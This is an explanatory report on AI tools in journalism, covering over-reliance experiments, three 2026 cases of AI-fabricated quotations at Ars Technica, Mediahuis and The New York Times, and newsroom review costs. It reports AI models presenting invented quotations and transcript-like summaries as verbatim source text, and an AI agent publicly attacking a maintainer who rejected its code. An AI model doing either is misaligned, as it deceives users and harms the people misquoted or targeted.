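Several interviewees found confidence scores unhelpful. The director of a Polish fact-checking organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason, such as the tool's main source being a scientist whose papers had often been retracted.

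The later Copenhagen experiment tested something similar, but with crowdworkers. One group got explanations of why the AI was certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents. That group used 32% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 36% for the group with no explanation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some participants found the explanations confusing. A plain sentence about a doubtful source might work better, but this experiment didn't test one.

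The fact-checkers disagreed about how a tool should describe its reasoning. Some wanted a simple account that they could pass on to readers, even if it didn't match what happened inside the model. Others worried that the tool might make up an account of its method. A log of the searches it ran and the pages it opened would avoid much of this problem, because software can record those directly, without relying on the model's description.

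### Remedies and what they cost

Showing passages without a verdict has the best evidence behind it. It helped in both Si and colleagues' and Jain and colleagues' experiments, and in neither did it make people less accurate when the AI was wrong. But it is slower. At the speeds in the earlier experiment, checking a draft with 60 statements would take about two and a half hours with passages and one hour with explanations. People on deadline will therefore be most tempted to abandon the safer method.

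A compromise is to show the passages first and the AI's verdict only after the user has made a judgement. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research which found that making people decide before seeing the AI's advice could reduce over-reliance. Neither of the main experiments with passages tested this order. Working this way would take at least as long as reading the passages alone, but users could still catch something they had missed when they saw the verdict.

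Showing people arguments for both sides has worked less well. In the 2023 experiment, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. People had to choose between two texts, and ChatGPT could argue fluently for the wrong side. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT simply asserted in one text that he was third and in the other that he was fifth. Jain and colleagues tried a similar debate with their newer assistant, and it neither helped nor harmed.

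Offering two possible answers has a similar weakness. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 difficult questions in which people saw a model's top two answers. This helped them when the model's first choice was right but did not help meaningfully when it was wrong. In a newsroom, two arguments would also give fact-checkers twice as much AI text to read, and they would still need to open the source.

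Prompts that make people stop and think can help, but the wording matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts in AI-assisted writing. People who got the "Assumptions" prompt missed errors least often, and those who got the "WhatIf" prompt missed them most often. This was the only statistically significant difference between the groups. A newsroom that adds such a prompt to its tool should therefore test it with planted errors before relying on it.

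None of these experiments tested a requirement that people open each source before they can copy an answer. The Copenhagen results suggest that this would fix only part of the problem, since people there opened most of the evidence voluntarily and still used over a third of the wrong verdicts. A stricter rule would make reporters select the words in the source that support each sentence. At two minutes each, 15 citations would take half an hour, about as long as an ordinary careful check, and reporters could still select words that don't quite support the sentence.

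A newsroom could save time by sending only doubtful claims to people, as in the design of Der Spiegel's tool. Jain and colleagues tested this on their full set of 1,918 sentences. The AI alone judged 87.7% of them correctly. When people who were shown quotations judged the 280 least certain sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy rose to 91.3%. At the speed these people worked, one person would need about 19 hours for the 280 sentences and about 130 hours for the full set.

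That result used the majority verdict of several people on each sentence. With one person per sentence, accuracy would have been about 90%, and many newsrooms don't have even one person check each sentence. The published rates imply that the AI misjudged roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided by itself.

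## False quotations at Ars Technica, Mediahuis and The New York Times

In the experiments, people accepted many of an AI tool's mistakes even with the evidence on the same screen. Three experienced journalists also accepted AI mistakes, in work they published. Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica, Peter Vandermeersch of the European newspaper group Mediahuis and Matina Stevis-Gridneff of The New York Times each used AI to find or summarise other people's words and published quotations that those people had never said. No editor caught any of the errors before publication, and the cases came to light between February and May 2026.

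### Ars Technica: passages from a blog post

On Friday 13 February, Ars Technica published a story by Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. It was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what seemed to be an AI agent, and a blog in the agent's name had then accused him of "gatekeeping". Shambaugh had described this on his own blog.

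Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints Edwards's explanation in full. He had been ill with Covid all week, and on the Friday he was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep, adding material from Shambaugh's new post to a draft from the day before. He tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The tool's content rules blocked the request because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into his notes as quotations. He was rushing to finish and didn't check the notes against the blog.

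Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. His blog blocks AI agents, so he supposed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up something plausible. Edwards's account is more specific. If it is right, ChatGPT had the whole post and still invented quotations, even though giving a model the source is the usual protection against that.

The false quotations were bland enough to go unnoticed before publication. One read, "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the sentence isn't in the blog. Shambaugh says Ars Technica never contacted him, so he had no chance to object beforehand. He and Ars Technica's readers noticed the problem soon after the article was published.

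Ars Technica took the article down on Friday 13 February, within hours of publishing it. 404 Media reports that the site removed it later that day, and MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* dates a retraction notice to the same Friday. A reader's comment under Shambaugh's post also copies a message from a long-serving Ars Technica staff member, who announced that afternoon that the site had pulled the story and would probably explain on Monday. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) instead dates the removal to Sunday 15 February, but TheWrap seems to have confused it with the apology that the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published that day.

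Fisher wrote that a review of recent work had found no other problems, and Ars Technica apologised to Shambaugh. On 27 February the site said its review was complete and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI. By the next day, Edwards's staff biography was in the past tense. Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed him.

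### Mediahuis: quotations from AI summaries

Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and then ran Mediahuis's Irish business. In October 2025 he became the group's "Journalism and Society" fellow, a job that included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). He wrote a newsletter about journalism, and some of its pieces also ran in Mediahuis newspapers.

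NRC, which Mediahuis owns, found false quotations in 15 of the suspended journalist's 53 pieces. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that there were dozens of them. The Journal reported that seven of the people quoted told NRC they hadn't made the statements.

The investigation started when Menno van den Bos, a freelance reporter, became suspicious of an article about a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). The article quoted eight people as if from that issue, but none of them appeared in it. One was Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, who had supposedly said that journalism's next frontier was "immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether she had said this, she answered, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot." Bell recounts in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that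 she then spent some time searching for anything similar she might have said. Google's AI summary led her to a speech by someone else, who had quoted her on another subject.

Vandermeersch admitted the error in a newsletter post, *I am admitting my mistake*. He had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and "Google Notebook" to summarise reports, then written from the summaries without going back to the reports. "Google Notebook" is presumably NotebookLM, which made the fewest errors in the Northwestern test on documents about TikTok. He doesn't say which tool produced which quotation, so the case isn't evidence against any particular tool.

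It also isn't clear who turned the summaries into quotations. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) asks whether the tools presented invented quotations as real or whether Vandermeersch put quotation marks around their paraphrases. The second would be a worse failing, because he would have known the words weren't the speaker's. His post contains support for both. He writes that language models produce "irresistible quotes", but also that he should have presented some statements as paraphrase and that some were his own interpretation. Bell objects that the words attributed to her couldn't have been a paraphrase, since there was nothing to paraphrase.

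Vandermeersch says he realised a few months before NRC's article that some quotations were wrong, but left them up. He says he used AI heavily in the last quarter of 2025. If that is right, false quotations had been online for at least 11 weeks when NRC published its findings on 19 March. Mediahuis temporarily suspended him that day. The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph removed the pieces they had run.

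### The New York Times: a summary laid out as a transcript

On 14 April 2026 The Times published an article by Stevis-Gridneff, its Canada bureau chief, about the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, winning a parliamentary majority after several opposition members joined his party. She quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that if "these turncoats" had any integrity left, they should resign that night and stand for election again.

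A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks (*The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, 2026). The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it, but these were an AI summary in the form of a transcript. The Times wouldn't name the tool.

Anyone who played the video could have found this out. The day after publication, a reader called Iris replied to Stevis-Gridneff's post on the social network Bluesky, saying she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later. The spokesperson said the delay occurred because the reporter doesn't use Bluesky regularly, which suggests that nobody else who could act on the reply saw it.

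The corrected article quotes a speech from April instead of March. According to the editors' note, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces, Poilievre didn't use the word "turncoats" in that speech. The note also calls the false quotation a summary of "his views about Canadian politics", whereas the spokesperson described it as a summary of his comments. If the note is more accurate, the tool may not have been summarising any one passage from a speech.

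By then the false version had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to the blog post *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. Cyca doubts that most people who read the false version will ever learn of the correction.

| | Ars Technica | Mediahuis | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A tool based on Claude Code, then ChatGPT | ChatGPT, Perplexity and "Google Notebook" | Not disclosed |
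| Request | Verbatim passages, then the reason for a refusal | Summaries of reports | A politician's latest remarks |
| Result | A paraphrase | Summaries, perhaps with invented quotations | A summary that looked like a transcript |
| Omitted check | Comparing the notes with the blog | Comparing the quotations with the reports | Playing the video |
| Who noticed | The misquoted man and readers | A freelance reporter | A reader |
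| Time before removal or correction | Hours | Probably months | 17 days |
| Known consequence for the journalist | Dismissal | Temporary suspension | None announced |

### How a search returns rewritten text

A language model asked to extract a passage writes it out again, choosing each word as a likely continuation of the ones before, whereas a browser's "find" function shows words that are already on the page. When the model has the source text, the likeliest next word is nearly always the one in the source, so the copy is usually right, but nothing guarantees it. The model generates quotation marks the same way it generates other characters, and can put them around a paraphrase as easily as around an exact copy.

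A model that rarely miscopies a word can still make mistakes over a long text. If it reproduces each word correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a 30-word quotation has a 97% chance of being perfect (0.999³⁰), but ten such quotations have only a 74% chance of all being perfect (0.999³⁰⁰).

The published errors went well beyond such slips. The journalists at Ars Technica and The Times were looking for source material and got a rewritten version that looked just like it. Vandermeersch, at Mediahuis, had asked for summaries, so he had less excuse for treating their wording as direct quotation. In each case, the text then went into notes or a draft, where nothing marked it as a model's output.

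The Times's tool also linked to a genuine video that didn't support the quotation. Checking the video would have taken longer than checking a web page, and a reporter in a hurry is more likely to glance at a transcript than to watch a speech.

Reporters choose quotations for their punch, which may give a false one a better chance of getting into print than the true ones around it. The quotation invented for Poilievre is short and angry, while his real remark, about letting constituents petition to remove a member who changes parties, is long and rather dull. If a tool returns 20 quotations, one of them false, a reporter who picks one at random has a 5% chance of picking the false one. If its sharper wording makes it three times as likely to be picked as any other, the chance rises to about 14% (3/22).

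### Comparing every quotation with its source

A simple text search, with no language model involved, could catch many false quotations. A newsroom could set it up like this:

1. The reporter attaches the original to each quotation, such as the web page, the report or a transcript.
2. The software ignores trivial differences, such as curly and straight quotation marks, and splits a quotation wherever the reporter has marked a cut.
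3. It searches the original for each part as an unbroken run of words.
4. If a part is missing, the software blocks publication until a person has compared the quotation with the original.

At Ars Technica, this check would have caught every false quotation, since Shambaugh's post was public and in plain text. Aftermath points out that the post was only a couple of pages long, so Edwards could have checked the quotations himself in his browser in a minute or two. The blog's block on AI agents could also stop an automated checker, in which case the reporter would have to save the page and attach the copy.

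A program has to compare the draft with the blog itself. Edwards's notes already contained the false quotations, so checking his draft against them would have missed them all.

Searching too widely can also lead a program to approve false quotations. Shambaugh's follow-up post reproduces one of them to complain about it, so a program that searched his whole website would now find an exact match and approve the quotation. Searching the entire web would be worse, because every site that copied the Ars Technica article before it came down would count as confirmation. The software should therefore check each quotation only against the document that the story cites.

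Most of Vandermeersch's false quotations would probably have failed the test as well, since he was summarising reports whose text could be checked. Bell's supposed remark had no original to attach, and a quotation without a source should fail automatically. But a failed test only helps if someone acts on it, and Vandermeersch, who apparently ran the newsletter himself, already knew that some of his quotations were wrong and didn't correct them. The software would have been more useful to the newspapers that reprinted his pieces, since their editors hadn't seen the AI summaries and had no reason to doubt a former chief executive.

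The Times's case is the hardest of the three because the source was a video. If the reporter had attached the AI tool's supposed transcript, the false quotation would have matched it. The newsroom would need a transcript from somewhere else, such as the politician's office or speech recognition software run on the recording. Cyca uses such software to find the right moment in an interview recording, then transcribes the words by hand. A search for "turncoats" in a transcript of Poilievre's speech would have found nothing, so the reporter would have had to listen to the recording.

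Speech recognition makes mistakes, so a strict match against its transcripts would raise many false alarms. The obvious fix is to accept near matches, for example by scoring

similarity = 1 − (words added, dropped or changed) / (words in the longer version)

If a mayor says, "The bridge will, um, stay closed until Friday", and the reporter leaves out the "um", one of eight words is missing, so the similarity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If the mayor says, "The bridge will not stay closed until Friday", and the reporter leaves out the "not", the similarity is again 0.875, but the quotation now means the opposite of what the mayor said. No threshold can accept the first quotation and reject the second, so the software should show the editor the differing words instead of a score.

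### What a text match misses

The software has nothing independent to search when a quotation comes from an unrecorded conversation. It also can't establish that a speaker exists. In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf published an interview with a "Tamara Harema", who said she had chartered a plane to leave the Middle East. DutchNews reported that the investigative group Bellingcat could find no such flight and that the woman's photograph appeared to be AI-generated. The newspaper removed the photograph. Matching the quotations to a transcript would not have exposed an impostor, because the transcript could be accurate whoever was speaking.

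The method also fails on translated quotations. When a Dutch newspaper quotes an American professor, it can properly print Dutch words she never used. The reporter could attach the original sentence and let the software match that, which would at least prove that the translation had a source. Someone who knows both languages would still have to judge the translation. Mediahuis publishes in both Dutch and English, so it would often face this problem.

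A match also doesn't show who said the words. Shambaugh's follow-up post includes a line from the default personality file of OpenClaw, the software behind the agent: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An article that attributed this line, or any of the dozens of reader comments below the post, to Shambaugh would pass because the words are on his page.

Finally, an accurate quotation can mislead if it leaves out part of the sentence. Poilievre began his real remark by calling it his personal opinion. A reporter could quote only the end, that "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out", and the software would approve the quotation. Readers might then mistake his opinion for party policy.

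These gaps limit the method, but it is still useful. It would have stopped the false quotations at Ars Technica and probably most of Vandermeersch's, and with an independent transcript it would have stopped the one at The Times. The larger uncertainty is how much time it would take on ordinary copy. A newsroom could find out by running it over a month of published articles and counting the false alarms and the real errors.

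### Why the known cases give no error rate

These cases are known only because someone happened to check, so they don't show whether false quotations from AI are common or rare in the news.

The people who checked these quotations were unusually well placed to do so. Shambaugh had his own blog, and his story was already attracting attention that week. Poilievre leads a national party, and a reader could look up his speeches. Bell studies journalism for a living, and a reporter contacted her. A false quotation attributed to a retired official in a short local story would meet none of these conditions. Three exposed cases would imply about 30 false AI quotations in total if outsiders expose one in ten, and about 3,000 if they expose one in a thousand.

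Longer lists have the same weakness. In *AI journalism mistakes*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of the "main" cases for the trade publication Press Gazette and asks readers to email any that are missing. This is a sensible way to serve the list's stated purpose of helping publishers learn from each other's mistakes, but it favours well-known outlets and embarrassing stories. The number of entries could rise because there are more errors or because more people are looking for them.

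The entries also describe very different kinds of incidents. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist, and became suspicious when the name on an invoice didn't match. The Australian site Crikey took down articles because a writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against its rules. Neither case involves a false quotation, so the number of entries isn't a count of false quotations.

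The figure of 15 pieces in 53, or 28%, is the closest these cases come to a rate, because NRC examined one writer's whole output. But that writer worked from AI summaries without checking them, and a reporter who opens every source could use the same tools and publish no false quotations. The cases also don't show whether AI has made quotations less accurate overall, because journalists misquoted people before AI existed and nobody has compared the two rates.

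These cases provide only weak evidence that haste led to the false quotations. Only Edwards reported being in a hurry, and he was also ill, short of sleep and using an unfamiliar tool, so nobody can tell how much the hurry mattered. Cyca thinks the wording of The Times's note suggests haste, which is plausible for a same-day article about a major political event, but the newspaper didn't give that explanation. Vandermeersch blamed his enthusiasm and his trust in the summaries. He wrote roughly two pieces a week, a slower pace than a live news desk's, so his case suggests that journalists can skip checks even without deadline pressure.

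All three explanations also come from the people or organisations at fault, none of whom published the exchange with the AI tool. Edwards's account is detailed and unflattering, which makes it easier to believe, but the Times disclosed much less.

### What the newsroom rules covered

Each outlet already had a rule about AI. According to Fisher's note, Ars Technica doesn't publish AI-generated material unless it labels the material clearly and presents it as a demonstration. This rule covers what appears on the site and, as Fisher described it, doesn't mention using AI to collect quotations for an article that a person then writes. Edwards stressed that he and Orland had written the text themselves, and Orland said he had always followed the rule to the best of his knowledge. A reporter using AI to collect quotations could sincerely believe he was following the rule until a paraphrase appeared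 in the article as a quotation.

The Times principles that InPublishing reprints require any use of generative AI to begin with facts that journalists have vetted, and editors to review the result. This rule suits AI summaries of finished articles but fits searches poorly, because a reporter looking for a politician's latest remarks has no vetted facts to begin with. eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* reports that the newspaper also bars staff from using AI to draft or significantly revise an article and warns them against unapproved models. The Times declined to tell Cyca whether AI-generated text may appear in articles as long as someone checks it. Its AI team had been much clearer with users of the Epstein search tool, telling them to verify findings against the cited documents.

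Mediahuis had the rule that best fits these cases. Its guidelines, which The Irish Times calls a model of clarity, require journalists to verify information with a reputable source, ensure that direct quotations are the actual words spoken, and correct mistakes promptly and openly. Vandermeersch broke all three requirements while advising colleagues on the responsible use of AI. Clear rules evidently aren't enough if no one else checks the quotations.

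Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* warns that generative AI could harm the quality and accuracy of science journalism, although it could also improve newsgathering and storytelling. This general warning applies to searches as well as drafting, but reporters also need to know what to check. ProPublica promises to tell readers when AI has played a meaningful role in reporting a story. A search for one quotation might not count as meaningful, but disclosure would at least give readers a reason to read more carefully.

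The best rule for quotations would specify the check and who does it. For example, an editor could be required to check the original source of every quotation in the draft that came from an AI tool. Reporters would then have to mark those quotations, which is easy to do while taking notes but hard to do later from memory.

### Blaming the journalist

All three organisations attributed the failure to the individual journalist. The Times wrote in its note that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. Fisher wrote that Ars Technica's rule "was not followed here", and Mediahuis's chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said much the same about his group's principles. None of these statements explained why nobody else had compared the quotations with their sources.

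There is a good case for holding the journalist responsible. A journalist who puts words in quotation marks promises that the person said them, and checking was quick in at least one of the cases. Bell argues that blaming a chatbot leaves little accountability. Edwards took full responsibility and cleared Orland, who he said had trusted him to supply accurate quotations.

That trust is also the weak point, because a second author and an editor offer no protection if each assumes that the first person has checked. The blog post *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* criticises Fisher's note for not describing any step that would prevent a repeat, and argues that publications need better ways to confirm accuracy whatever tools a reporter uses. This is the stronger argument about prevention, because reporters will fall ill again and dismissing one of them doesn't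 ensure that a second person checks the next story.

The penalties bore little relation to the number of errors. Edwards lost his job over one article, while Mediahuis announced only a temporary suspension for Vandermeersch over 15, and The Times announced no penalty for its bureau chief. Cyca suspects that seniority protects people, and contrasts the bureau chief with Alex Preston, a freelance critic. The Times reportedly ended its relationship with Preston after an AI tool he had used copied from another newspaper's review. The two cases differ, however, because Preston had used AI to write parts of his review, while the bureau chief had used it to search. Employers may also impose penalties without announcing them.

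The Times has different AI rules for freelancers and staff. On 12 May it sent freelancers a memo forbidding them to submit anything that generative AI had produced or altered (reprinted in Pugliese, *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*). They may use it for little more than brainstorming. A spokesperson told CJR that the reminder had nothing to do with recent events (*Erroneous AI*, 2026). The newspaper told Harrison Dupré that staff have separate guidelines and a set of approved AI tools. The Poilievre quotation came from a staff member, so a stricter rule for freelancers wouldn't have prevented it.

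Severe penalties may also slow down corrections. Ars Technica removed its article within hours partly because Edwards asked his boss to take it down once he realised what had happened. Vandermeersch kept quiet for months. Journalists who have seen what happened to Edwards may decide it is safer to hope nobody notices. A newsroom could reduce that risk by treating promptly admitted errors more leniently than hidden ones, and by giving readers an address for reporting false quotations that doesn't depend on one reporter checking Bluesky.

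## What a human check costs: Norwegian newsrooms, Quartz and McClatchy

Comparing every AI-found quotation with its source takes staff time. Publishers often promise that AI will free up journalists' time, which a newsroom can spend on checking or on publishing more stories. At one Norwegian newspaper, reporters take at most a couple of minutes to check a short AI text. At the business site Quartz, one reporter published at least 52 articles in a day, apparently with heavy use of AI.

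The AI systems in these newsrooms mostly write summaries, headlines or whole articles and don't retrieve evidence. The work of reviewing their output is still relevant to AI search, because in both cases a person has to compare a model's text with a source before publication. Retrieved evidence usually takes longer to check, since the journalist often hasn't read the source.

### A second model checks the first

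VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day. For each one, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and similar details. A second model checks each suggestion before a journalist reviews it and, depending on the newsroom, an editor does too. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, explains that the checks run from the cheapest checker to the people responsible for the story.

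In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all newsrooms using the system. At that rate, it would spare VG's journalists about 33 bad suggestions a day, or about half an hour's work if each takes a minute.

The rejection rate doesn't show how many faults get through. Suppose the first model makes 600 attempts, 90 of them faulty, and the second model rejects 100. The table uses invented figures to compare a good second model with a poor one.

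| | Good second model | Poor second model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty attempts rejected | 80 | 30 |
| Sound attempts rejected | 20 | 70 |
| Faulty attempts that reach a journalist | 10 | 60 |
| Faults among the 500 attempts that pass | 2% | 12% |

Both models reject one attempt in six, but the poor one passes six times as many faults. A newsroom would have to label a sample of the attempts that passed, as well as those that failed, to tell the models apart. The second model is also likely to miss some of the same errors as the first, especially if both were trained on similar material.

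A second model could also make journalists less careful, as any tool that is usually right can. Suppose a journalist who checks alone catches 50 of 100 errors. If a second model first removes 40 and the journalist then catches only 6 of the remaining 60, the newspaper publishes 54 errors, four more than it would have without the model.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* that outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy also use AI systems to research, write and fact-check.

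### Why the reporter's check is quick

Human review here means a check by a person who can reject the AI's output before publication. Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations what it costs them, and none had measured it. The best estimates come from Jan Stian Vold, development editor of the regional daily Bergens Tidende, whose reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. They are not allowed to use AI to write these stories, but an AI tool writes a short version of each finished one.

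| Task | Estimated time per short version |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes it by hand | 3–5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI's version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks the AI's version | 1–2 minutes |

If an editor would also have read a handwritten version, the tool saves between one and nearly five minutes per story. Over 15 to 20 stories, that is between 15 minutes and about an hour and a half a day for the whole newsroom. Even the higher figure is less than the two hours it takes to fully check the 60-statement draft in the Der Spiegel example. If the editor's check is extra work, the slowest case takes a minute longer than writing by hand (2 + 2 minutes against 3).

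The editor guesses that about one short version in ten needs fixing, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the AI has left out what the reporter considers the main point. Hallucinations almost never occur, and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner isn't a neutral observer, since Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre Trattner directs, as the article discloses. But the basic explanation is convincing. A reporter who has just written a story knows what a correct summary looks like and only has to read the AI's version.

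Someone who didn't do the original work has to find out what the right answer is before checking it. Trattner contrasts Bergens Tidende with a survey of 1,150 American employees by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, in which people needed nearly two hours to deal with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Office documents are longer than news summaries, so who does the checking explains only part of the difference in time.

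Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations were "surprisingly common". Johansson meant AI-generated content in general, whereas the Bergens Tidende editor meant summaries of stories that reporters had just finished. A narrow task may produce fewer errors, or a well-informed checker may deal with them faster. Trattner can't distinguish between these explanations.

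### Checking evidence that nobody has read

A journalist who uses AI to search an archive is usually in the same position as the office worker. The journalist uses the search to avoid reading all the documents, so they can't check the answer from memory.

Reading time alone makes some checks much longer than others. Suppose journalists read 240 words a minute. Checking a 120-word summary of their own story takes 30 seconds. An editor who hasn't read the 1,200-word story needs five and a half minutes to read both. A reporter whose AI search cites ten pages of 480 words each needs 20 minutes to read the pages, before calling anyone or looking for a second source.

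Omissions are also harder to notice when a reporter searches an archive they haven't read. Reporters at Bergens Tidende can see when the AI has left out the main point because they know what it was.

Even so, checking retrieved evidence can take far less time than finding it by hand. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive*, reports that a tool at the British publisher Reach found a local story on page 33 of a 35-page planning document. At 480 words a page, reading the whole document would take 70 minutes, while reading page 33 alone would take two minutes. A reporter could also read the pages on either side and still save over an hour. A tool saves the most time when it points to one exact page and the least when it writes a long answer from many sources.

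The Norwegian case closest to AI search comes from Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in Røros. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, its editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold (2026), describes asking a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting. Several times the summary contained quotations, although the minutes had none. The content wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said the quoted words.

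A reporter who had been at the meeting might have noticed the faulty quotations at once, but one who relied on the summary instead of reading the minutes would have had no reason to suspect them, because the content was roughly right. Fjell-Ljom added a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer, and this reduced the problem, though the paper gives no figures. A plain text search would have caught every one of these quotations with almost no effort. Fjell-Ljom's editors prefer fixed rules to generative AI where rules are enough.

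Across more than a hundred stories, the models also mixed up dates and sums, left out important context and drew firmer conclusions than the sources supported. Many of these errors take longer to find than a false quotation, because a checker has to understand the document to notice them.

### Fifty-two articles in a day

Quartz was once an admired business publication. Most of its website is now the work of one reporter who apparently relies heavily on AI. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under the reporter's byline on 8 October 2026 and estimated a daily output of around 20,000 words. The reporter's subjects ranged from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles rewrite other outlets' reporting.

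An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so

480 / 52 ≈ 9.2 minutes per article

That time has to cover choosing the story, reading the source, prompting the AI, reading the result, adding a headline and publishing. The articles average about 385 words (20,000 / 52). At 240 words a minute, reading one takes 1.6 minutes, and reading a 600-word source takes another 2.5. About five minutes remain. Even if the reporter spent all of that on checking, they could check only two or three statements at two minutes each. A 12-hour day without breaks would allow just under 14 minutes per article.

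The reporter may have prepared some of the articles earlier, and other people may have worked on them without a byline. But according to Futurism's *The Spanfeller Touch*, Quartz had only two editorial staff left after its sale to the Canadian company Redbrick in 2025. Unless it has hired since, few people could have helped.

Nine minutes an article is an extreme pace even for AI-assisted journalism. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune who often has AI draft articles from press releases and analysts' notes, once produced seven stories in a day, or one every hour or more. The Currency treated this as remarkable. Lichtenberg told Adami, in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, that AI tools became more useful once he could click through to their sources. A reporter with nine minutes per article would have little time to read those sources.

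None of this proves that Quartz's articles are inaccurate, as Hobson (2026) notes in *Quartz after the obituary*. One AI-detection tool rated two of the articles as entirely AI-generated, but Hobson adds that such tools can't establish how someone wrote an article. A careful rewrite of an accurate report may contain no errors. But if the original is wrong, the reporter is unlikely to find out in nine minutes, and the rewrite gives the next AI search one more article that seems to confirm the mistake. Gizmodo's *Quartz’s New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop* reports that an AI writer Quartz used under its previous owner drew on sources that were partly AI-generated themselves.

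The strategy may make business sense. Quartz has launched a six-part investigative podcast, and its newsletters still seem to contain original journalism. Hobson suggests that cheap web articles might help pay for such work, but doesn't know enough about Quartz's finances to judge. Even if they do, the time saved goes into other journalism rather than into checking the web articles.

### McClatchy's case for its AI tool

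McClatchy, an American chain of about 30 local newspapers, began rolling out a tool called the "content scaling agent" in early 2026. A journalist gives it links to published McClatchy stories and chooses an audience and a length. The tool, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, then writes a summary, an explainer or a video script (TheWrap, *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*). McClatchy's instructions for the tool require a person to review the result before publication.

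A labour negotiator for McClatchy told the union at the Sacramento Bee that the tool would let journalists spend more time on original reporting, according to CJR. Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, gave another reason for it at a staff meeting in March: "We need more stories and we need more inventory." The same time can't serve both aims, because an editor who saves 20 minutes on one version of a story can spend them with a reporter or on another version.

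McClatchy has strong financial reasons to want more traffic. In November, executives told staff that the company had lost 17% of its paid digital subscribers and 39% of its unique visitors in a year, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). They presented automation as a way to keep the business going. The tool can evidently attract readers. WNIP's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* reports that it wrote four of the company's five top articles in April. Nelson said some AI versions had done better than the originals.

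Journalists have reason to feel pressure, though none of these accounts mentions a fixed quota of AI stories. McClatchy has made AI use part of its job descriptions and performance reviews, according to WNIP. Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* reports that executives also warned reluctant staff they could lose their jobs if they didn't embrace AI-written articles.

### What McClatchy's reviewers missed

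In April the Sacramento Bee used the tool for an article on the congressman Eric Swalwell, who faced accusations of sexual assault and later resigned. One sentence confused the experiences of different women who had accused him. The reporters who worked on the original story reviewed the AI version and missed the error. After someone noticed it, the newspaper removed the sentence without publishing a correction, which CJR calls an apparent violation of company policy.

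McClatchy disputes that the sentence was false. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual. According to the company, an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement.

On either account, the case shows the limits of Trattner's explanation. The people who knew the story best did the check, as they do at Bergens Tidende, but still passed a sentence that an editor then had to remove. People who know what a sentence should mean may read that meaning into it. Stories with several anonymous sources need a slower check, in which the reporter traces each statement back to the notes.

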